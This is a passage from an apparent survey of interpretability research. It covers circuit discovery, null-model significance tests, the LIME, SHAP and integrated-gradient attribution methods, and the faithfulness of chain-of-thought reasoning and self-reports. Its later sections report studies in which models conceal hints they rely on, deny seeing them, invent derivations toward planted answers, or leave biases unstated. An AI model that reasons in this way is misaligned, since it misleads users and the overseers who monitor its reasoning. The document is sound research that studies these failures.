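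Two circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, copy a token that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits using groups of tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that appeared for most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

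To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished them. The researchers conclude that the software picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. They suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which is more informative than publishing a single diagram. They did not look for differences between individual token positions or features, where some specialisation could remain.

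### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Asking more questions helps only if the conclusion matches the kind of question asked. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about language models into three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. A claim of association is that two things go together. A claim of intervention is that changing one changes the other. A counterfactual claim is that a change would have made a difference in a single case.

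If a probe can predict from the activations at one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request, then those activations contain information about refusal. The layer may still play no part in producing the refusal, because something earlier in the network could affect both. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer does influence refusal under the conditions tested. Other parts of the network may also influence it, and the result may not hold for a new jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals. A counterfactual question would be what change to the activations would have made the model refuse one jailbreak that succeeded, and the answer would apply only to that run.

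Counterfactuals cannot be observed in medicine, because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. They seem easier to test in a language model, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further assumptions, because someone has to specify what stays fixed when a state changes. Their view seems too pessimistic for questions about particular numbers in a particular run. It is reasonable for the question of whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful. Testing that requires first deciding which numbers the recognition consists of, and the category "recognising harm" comes from the person asking.

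Even a well-run intervention may show only that a component is sufficient for an output. In the two-pathway model, setting A to 1 always makes the output 1, but setting A to 0 changes nothing, so A is not necessary. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found many such cases in three small language models. In one case, the model had to name the killer of the main character's father in *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run in which the model only had to name the main character, and the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba".

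Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, for this question and others like it. Across the models, the full group made the wrong name more likely than the right one in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect alone. A researcher who had tested only the full group might have concluded that these 12 neurons were responsible for the answer, when either of two smaller, separate groups would have been enough. Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale.

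Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In some typical cases, researchers overwrote activations and described the result with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". In others, they only trained a probe but used a verb that suggests a cause. The proportion depends on how the annotators matched ordinary verbs to levels of causal claim. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

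### Comparing a model with one that has nothing to find

A simple precaution, as with the salmon, is to try the method on something that lacks what the researcher is looking for. For a language model, this can be a null model, a network with the same architecture but without the mechanism in question. Researchers usually make one by replacing some or all of the trained weights with random numbers.

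The researcher applies the same method to the real model and to B null models and scores each result with a statistic T, such as probe accuracy. The p-value is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the symbol # counts the null models that score at least as high as the real one. If 3 out of 100 do so, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p-value means that such a high score would be unusual if the real model were just another null model. Adding 1 to the top and bottom prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the rate of false alarms within the chosen limit. The test needs no retraining, and 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

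*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three probing experiments with 100 null models each. Two of them used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In the first of these, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes at all layers did much better than random guessing, but none of their results were statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer of a BERT with random weights.

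A random network has learned nothing about films, but it still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different lists of numbers, and a probe can learn which lists go with good reviews. The words and labels can therefore explain much of the probe's success. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though not enough to pass the test.

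The second experiment used 500 sentences and probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Only BERT's middle layers beat the null models, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers. Comparing BERT with the null models therefore measures what its training adds, which is usually what interests researchers who say that a model "represents" syntax.

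In the third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, one of the smaller Pythia models. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. By the last random layer, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones.

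That number measures the gap relative to the spread among the random networks, so it can be very large even though the researchers describe the improvement itself as slight. Much of the geography was already in the embeddings, which are also learned in training. The experiment therefore shows what the layers add to the embeddings. A null model with random embeddings would have shown what the whole model had learned about places.

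A badly chosen null model makes the test too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives an example from networks trained to solve physics equations, where the concepts of interest vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, so every smooth concept in the study easily beat its shuffled version. The researchers instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null models, because these also compute smooth functions.

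Testing against a null model matters for more than probes, since random networks have also produced convincing saliency maps, features and circuits. But even with a good null model, passing the test rules out only the alternative that the null model represents. It cannot show that the model uses what the method found, or that no other explanation fits. In the two-pathway model, the circuit {A} reproduces the output perfectly and would beat most random networks, but it is only half of the mechanism.

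In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons mattered just as consistently for new questions. Even so, this successful comparison left open whether they held the model's knowledge of capitals.

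Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, and the preference barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was. The model needed this steady signal to answer, but there was no evidence that the signal contained anything specific to Paris. The comparison with random neurons was a fair test of whether the group mattered, but testing the claim about knowledge required comparing the same neurons across different questions.

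### Where the framework does not apply

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes three kinds of work from the framework. The first is exploratory research, which is meant to produce hypotheses, so demanding p-values at that stage would be premature. The second is usability studies, which examine what people understand rather than whether a surrogate matches the model. The third is work on systems that researchers can't describe as a network of causes with a fixed range of inputs.

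The waiting room that Pafla and colleagues describe falls outside these limits. They want to know whether an explanation restores the queue, which can't be determined by measuring the error between a surrogate and a model. Judging explanations by their usefulness still requires a comparison. People who make better decisions after reading an explanation might have done just as well with a meaningless one, and the only way to find out is a trial that includes meaningless explanations.

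## Saliency maps and simple models fitted to a model's answers

The scores in a saliency map often come from a very simple surrogate, a sum with one term for each part of the prompt. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found that six published methods, including LIME, all used this form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here the explainer divides the prompt into $M$ units, such as words. The variable $z'_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the unit's contribution, and $\phi_0$ is the score when every unit is absent. The sum cannot represent words that change each other's effect, so if "good" contributes +1, it does so whatever word comes before it.

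Before the model produces any answers, the explainer also has to decide whether the units are tokens, words or phrases, and what it means for one to be absent. The usual options are to delete the unit, replace it, or average over many replacements. Finally, the explainer decides which altered prompts, or perturbations, to run the model on.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which finds the scores by regression. For text, the program makes many copies of a passage with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

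$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output on the altered passage $z$, and $z'$ is a list of 1s and 0s showing which words remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like the original passage $x$. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many words can have a score.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose words as the units of explanation because people can read them, even if the model uses other features. They acknowledge that readable units can fail. For example, a map of image patches cannot explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. A weighted sum of the units may also fit the model's answers poorly, even near the original input, though the user can measure the error.

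LIME can be very informative when its units suit the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts not used in training. LIME showed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal. It relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

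### Shapley values and the phrase "not good"

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. To apply them to text, start with every word absent, add the words one at a time, and record how much the output changes when each word arrives. A word's score is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

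$F$ is the set of all words, $S$ is a set of words already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those words are present. A 20-word sentence has more than a million such sets, so software usually evaluates only a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee's program, SHAP, can do this with LIME's regression and special weights.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, absent units must get zero, and a unit's score must not fall if the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much in every context. But their proof assumes a fixed definition of "absent", and the unique scores change if that definition changes.

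Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a passage and gives "not good" a score of −1. The table shows its scores for every combination of keeping or removing the two words, first when the explainer deletes "good" to remove it, then when it replaces "good" with "bad". The explainer removes "not" by deleting it in both cases.

| Words present | Score with deletion | Score with "bad" for an absent "good" |
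|---|---|---|
| Neither | Empty passage: 0 | "bad": −1 |
| "good" | "good": +1 | "good": +1 |
| "not" | "not": 0 | "not bad": +0.5 |
| Both | "not good": −1 | "not good": −1 |

If words are removed by deletion, adding "good" first raises the score by 1 and adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding "not" first leaves the score unchanged and adding it after "good" lowers the score by 2, so its value is −1. A reader could easily conclude that "good" was irrelevant, even though deleting it would change the score from −1 to 0.

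With "bad" as the stand-in, "good" raises the score by 2 if it is added first and lowers it by 1.5 if it is added second, an average of +0.25. "Not" raises the score by 1.5 if added first and lowers it by 2 if added second, an average of −0.25. If the explainer goes back to deletion but treats "not good" as one phrase, the phrase gets the whole −1. The model is the same in every case. The deletion scores explain why "not good" scores lower than an empty passage, while the scores with "bad" explain why it scores the same as "bad". Both questions are reasonable, but readers can't tell from a highlighted phrase which one is being answered.

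LIME also requires a choice of how to weight the passages. If the program uses deletion and weights all four passages equally, the best-fitting sum gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, as before, but it is wrong by half a point on every passage. If each missing word halves a passage's weight, "good" gets about −0.33 and "not" about −1.33. No weighting can make the sum fit all four passages, because "good" has opposite effects with and without "not".

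Scoring groups of features can help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot capture some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. The right group is obvious in "not good", but in a sarcastic paragraph the explainer may have to decide where the sarcasm begins.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. It is quick to compute for anyone with access to the model's weights, but it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

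Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. With several inputs, the scores again add up to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at the baseline.

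Methods can share this property and still disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They present integrated gradients as the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They derive the method from other sets of axioms, so the explainer has to choose among axioms.

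The baseline is particularly awkward for text. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image to represent the absence of objects, and embeddings of all zeros for text. Unlike a black image, which is still an image, a zero embedding does not correspond to any text. They report that the zero baseline works anyway, and suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Even so, the line from the baseline to the prompt passes through inputs that the model would never receive from a user.

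### Early tests and an impossibility result

A saliency map for an image can look convincing without reflecting what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model.

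The results for integrated gradients depended on how people compared the maps. The shape of a bird remained visible after researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the input's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

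The test images can also be partly responsible for a failed check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for trained networks and produced visibly different maps for random networks. Any method can easily look right on an image with a single object, and the same may be true of a passage with only a few meaningful words.

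For text, many researchers hoped to avoid these methods by reading a model's attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence did not show that the original weights were useless.

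*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute was mostly about small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many such mechanisms. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

The most general objection to additive scores came from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. The result covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that a feature which acts independently of the others gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are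 both. For any way of drawing a conclusion from such scores,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second hypothesis is true. Tossing a coin without consulting the model gives one half for each, which is as good as the limit allows.

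For example, suppose two loan models take income as their only input, and both give a 50% chance of approval at the baseline income and at the applicant's income. Between those incomes, the chance falls and then rises in the first model, and rises and then falls in the second. The score must equal the difference between the chances at the two incomes, so it is zero in both models. But a small raise would increase the applicant's chance of approval in the first model and reduce it in the second.

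The theorem is about guarantees across a class of models flexible enough to include such pairs, so a method could still do well on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on tabular and image data, training ten networks for each dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first choosing a question, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

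The theorem assumes continuous inputs, and the experiments did not include text, but the practical advice still applies to text. The way to find out what would happen if "good" were "great" is to make the substitution and run the model.

### Explaining one model with another

These explanations are harder to produce for a commercial language model. Integrated gradients requires the model's weights, which most people cannot get, and perturbation methods require many queries. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running LIME on 50 examples, with 1,000 altered prompts each, would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. One alternative is to explain a cheap or open model and hope the explanation also holds for the expensive one.

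Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how often this hope is justified. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time. For each model they recorded the log-odds of its answer and the change that each deletion caused:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

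Like the other methods, this one requires us to choose what to compare. For the sentiment scores of "not good", it gives "good" −1 and "not" −2, which add up to more than the whole change.

Chlenski and colleagues used $r^2$ to measure how well one model's numbers predict another's. The median across pairs was 0.72 for the log-odds but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. For comparison, shuffled scores gave 0.18 and repeated runs gave at least 0.91. When they deleted single words instead, agreement fell to 0.17. An open model may therefore give the same answers as a closed one but poorly predict which words produced the closed model's answers.

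"Same answer, different reasons" is still too simple a summary. Models that mostly answer correctly will have similar log-odds just because they separate true statements from false ones. The two figures were 0.50 and 0.43 among questions where the right answer was yes, and 0.41 and 0.43 among the others. Where both models were right, they agreed more about the effects of the sentences than about the log-odds.

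Some disagreement is likely whenever a passage supports the answer twice, since one model may rely on the first statement and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose examples come from tables of data, gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. If equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same across models and put one feature above the other. This limit applies to a borrowed explanation, which has to stay the same across models, but not to an explanation of a single model.

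Borrowing works best when the evidence is concentrated in one sentence. For the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would have succeeded 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question succeeded 63% of the time. For the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would succeed.

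The same experiments are relevant to the old dispute about attention, because they show that similar attention is no reason to expect two models to rely on the same evidence. Average attention was very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another model's answers. This comparison could miss a link between attention and the size of an effect, because attention weights are never negative, while a deletion can push an answer either way.

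Liu and colleagues report much better results for borrowed explanations, partly because they use a different measure. They fit a LIME or SHAP surrogate to a cheap model and check how often it predicts an expensive model's answers to altered prompts. On sentences from film reviews, a LIME surrogate fitted to Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for one fitted to GPT-4o itself. On exam questions, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%. Two surrogates can score the words differently and still make similar predictions, so these results do not contradict the low agreement that Chlenski and colleagues found. If most alterations leave the answer unchanged, even a surrogate that always predicted the original answer would do well.

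Before using a cheap model's surrogates to explain an expensive model, Liu and colleagues check on up to 50 inputs that these surrogates are at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's own. They then use the cheap model only for prompts on which both models give the same answer, and pay for a full explanation from the expensive model for the rest. For GPT-4o, this reduced costs by about 90%.

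The borrowed scores were also useful in practice. When Liu and colleagues added misleading worked examples to GPT-4o's prompts, its accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%. Removing the examples with negative scores raised accuracy to 94.0% using the borrowed scores and 94.2% using GPT-4o's own. Removing examples at random raised it to 87.1%. For this purpose, it may not matter much whether the two models would agree about individual words.

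The latest models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and limited access is making newer models harder to test. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users cannot get the probabilities that the method needs from those models.

### Answers longer than a word

A yes-or-no answer is easy to score, but for generated text the explainer also has to choose a way to turn each answer into a number. Liu and colleagues asked for short answers to 200 factual questions, altered the questions, and used a separate language model to measure how similar each new answer was to the original. The result explains similarity as measured by that second model, which might score "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" as close.

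Longer answers make this harder. A page of advice may contain one sentence the reader cares about, and a single score for the whole page could hide what influenced that sentence. An explainer could instead keep the original answer fixed and measure how each deletion changes its probability. But that would explain the model's particular wording, when it could have given the same advice in many other ways. Chlenski and colleagues restrict their study to classification for a similar reason, while noting that people use language models for open-ended text in the vast majority of cases. The evidence for saliency maps is therefore strongest for classification, which most users rarely ask for.

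### Formulas fitted to a model's answers

A researcher can also fit a surrogate to thousands of answers to learn how a model treats a whole class of cases. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, did this for estimates of heart disease risk. They picked 20 known risk factors from the medical literature, generated 20,000 imaginary patients, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each patient's ten-year risk. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's answers to get a coefficient for each factor. The coefficient for waist-to-hip ratio was about nine times as large for Claude as for GPT-4. For Gemini it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

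Han and colleagues tested the formulas on records of 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. All three ranked people's risk slightly better than two standard medical calculators. This is good evidence that the formulas contain real medical knowledge, but it does not show that they match the language models, because a formula could predict heart attacks well and still misdescribe how GPT-4 arrives at its estimates.

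The formulas clearly differ from the models in some respects. When Han and colleagues asked the models for estimates of kidney function, the answers clustered around certain values, while the formulas produced a smooth spread. They regard the smoothness as an advantage, and for a medical calculator it is. But the formulas leave out the clustering, which an explanation of the models should account for.

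The kidney experiment also shows that this approach can uncover differences among models. An equation from 2009 raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, an adjustment that medical experts have since rejected because it has no biological basis and can hide kidney disease. Han and colleagues kept the form of that equation and fitted the size of the adjustment to each model's answers, which gave 15% for GPT-4, 23% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini. The researchers supplied the categories "Black" and "White" and the assumption that race multiplies the estimate by a constant. The formula did not require any adjustment, so the differences among the models were a discovery.

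A result close to zero is less informative. Han and colleagues warn that a formula may show no bias because the researcher chose the wrong variables or the wrong kind of equation. Suppose a model overestimated heart risk for young women and underestimated it for older women by the same amount. A formula with a single coefficient for sex could average the two errors to zero, as happened with the score for "good".

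## Reasons the model writes for its own answers

A language model can explain its answer in a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes before the answer, or in a self-report, which it writes afterwards when someone asks why it gave that answer. Only the chain of thought can change the answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also points out that a chain of thought can come before an answer without affecting it. Anthropic traced Claude's internal features and found examples of reasoning that contributed to the answer and reasoning that did not. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it had features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning included a calculation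 that the researchers found no sign of internally. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

### Where the reasons come from

Unlike the units of a saliency map, which a researcher chooses, the reasons and steps in a rationale are of kinds that the model learned from human writing. A rationale can therefore contain imported categories that no researcher put there. People wrote most of that material to teach, persuade or justify, and none of them could inspect their own neurons. A model that rejects a loan application is likely to cite the debt-to-income ratio because loan officers do, whether or not the ratio determined its decision. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 also comes from how people describe addition.

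Later training does little to correct this. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward correct answers, whether or not the model describes its computation accurately. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which such training lowered faithfulness scores by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested an open model, OLMo-3, after several stages of training. They placed a wrong answer in a tag beside each question and examined the cases in which the model adopted it. After training on example solutions, the model failed to acknowledge the tag in about 43% of these cases, and some of its other responses were candid ("I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why"). After training on preferences between pairs of responses, the figure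 was 57%, and the model tended to invent a derivation that ended at the planted answer. A final stage that rewarded correct answers made no significant difference. The study covered one model and 100 questions, so other training recipes may have different effects.

### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's self-reports should not be called explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the software runs the model again on a prompt that includes the answer and the new question. Sarkar says that this second run cannot report on the weights, activations or training data behind the first because it has no access to them. The self-report is therefore just another output, which Sarkar calls an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

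Users may wrongly treat the reasons a model gives as inside information. Two New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real. It replied that it was and that legal databases contained it, but the case did not exist. Sarkar suggests that chatbots should state that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer. Users can weigh these arguments without knowing anything about the model. Such arguments are often more useful to them anyway, since someone checking a spreadsheet formula wants to know how the formula works, not how the model came up with it.

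Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees a link between the two runs, but wrong that a link is impossible. When a transformer writes a self-report, it can attend to its internal states at earlier positions, including the position where it chose the answer. The software either stores those states or recomputes them from the same text. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-reports by their value for prediction. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Other models then had to predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

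$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a self-report is an output like any other.

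The model could have described its general habits without consulting the computation behind its answer. The test also used data with named variables, such as age and type of chest pain, so the model did not have to find its own categories. Even so, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

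### Influences that models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a more direct test in 2023. They altered prompts to push models towards particular answers, then checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the influence. The answers shifted, but the reasoning did not mention why. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models. The models disclosed using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing any hint while following one.

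Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models on ordinary questions. They paired questions so that one answer must be yes and the other no, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. They gave 4,834 pairs to 15 leading models and one without post-training, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

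Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered no 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. One response gave a correct reason based on the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no 126 times out of 200. One of those responses gave the reason that "south" supposedly means little between continents.

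The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these pairs may result from differences in recall rather than rationalisation, since a change of wording can affect which facts a model recalls. In the typical model, only the facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs. But in 18% of them the model kept its facts and changed its argument, which differences in recall cannot explain.

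A model's stated reasons can also omit what influenced its decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggested concepts that might affect hiring, loan and admissions decisions, and wrote versions of each application with and without them. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application included a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision differed between the two versions, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. The method can find only biases involving concepts that the first model suggested, so its categories are also imported, but the experiment tests whether each one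 affects decisions.

### Editing the reasoning

A model may fail to mention a hint and still rely on the steps it wrote. Researchers test for this reliance by changing the steps. Lanham and colleagues developed several ways to do this, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises.

| Change to the reasoning | What it tests | Result if the model relies on the steps |
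|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and demand an answer | Whether the remaining steps were needed | The answer often changes |
| Insert a mistake | Whether the answer depends on the content of the steps | The answer follows the mistake |
| Replace it with dots | Whether the model can do without the steps | The answer often changes |
| Reword it but keep the meaning | Whether the meaning matters or only the exact words | The answer stays the same |

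These tests can mislead when a model has two ways to reach an answer. If it can add two numbers correctly both silently and in writing, truncating the written steps won't change its answer, even though those steps may accurately describe the silent calculation. Lanham and colleagues therefore warn that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. A single changed answer may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

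In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning of two large models at many points and made them answer at each one. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations, and had a separate monitoring model look for a conclusion in the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers and the probes were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitoring model could find a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the rates at which the probes and the monitoring model improved was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions was also for show.

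In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) challenged the hint experiments by editing the models' reasoning. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that ended at a hinted answer did not mention the hint. Yet in many settings, replacing these chains with dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time. In another test, they took reasoning that a model had written with the hint present and attached it to the same question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so part of the hint's influence had passed through the reasoning.

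Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these rationales are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list every influence. When they sampled 16 chains of thought, one model mentioned a professor's suggestion in at least one of them nearly 90% of the time. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata. This defence works for someone who wants to know whether the written steps matter. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, who will see only one rationale and can be misled by it because it carries the influence of something it omits.

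### When a model needs to write things down

The best argument for trusting chains of thought is that models need them for long calculations. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model cannot easily hide an influence that requires such a calculation. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

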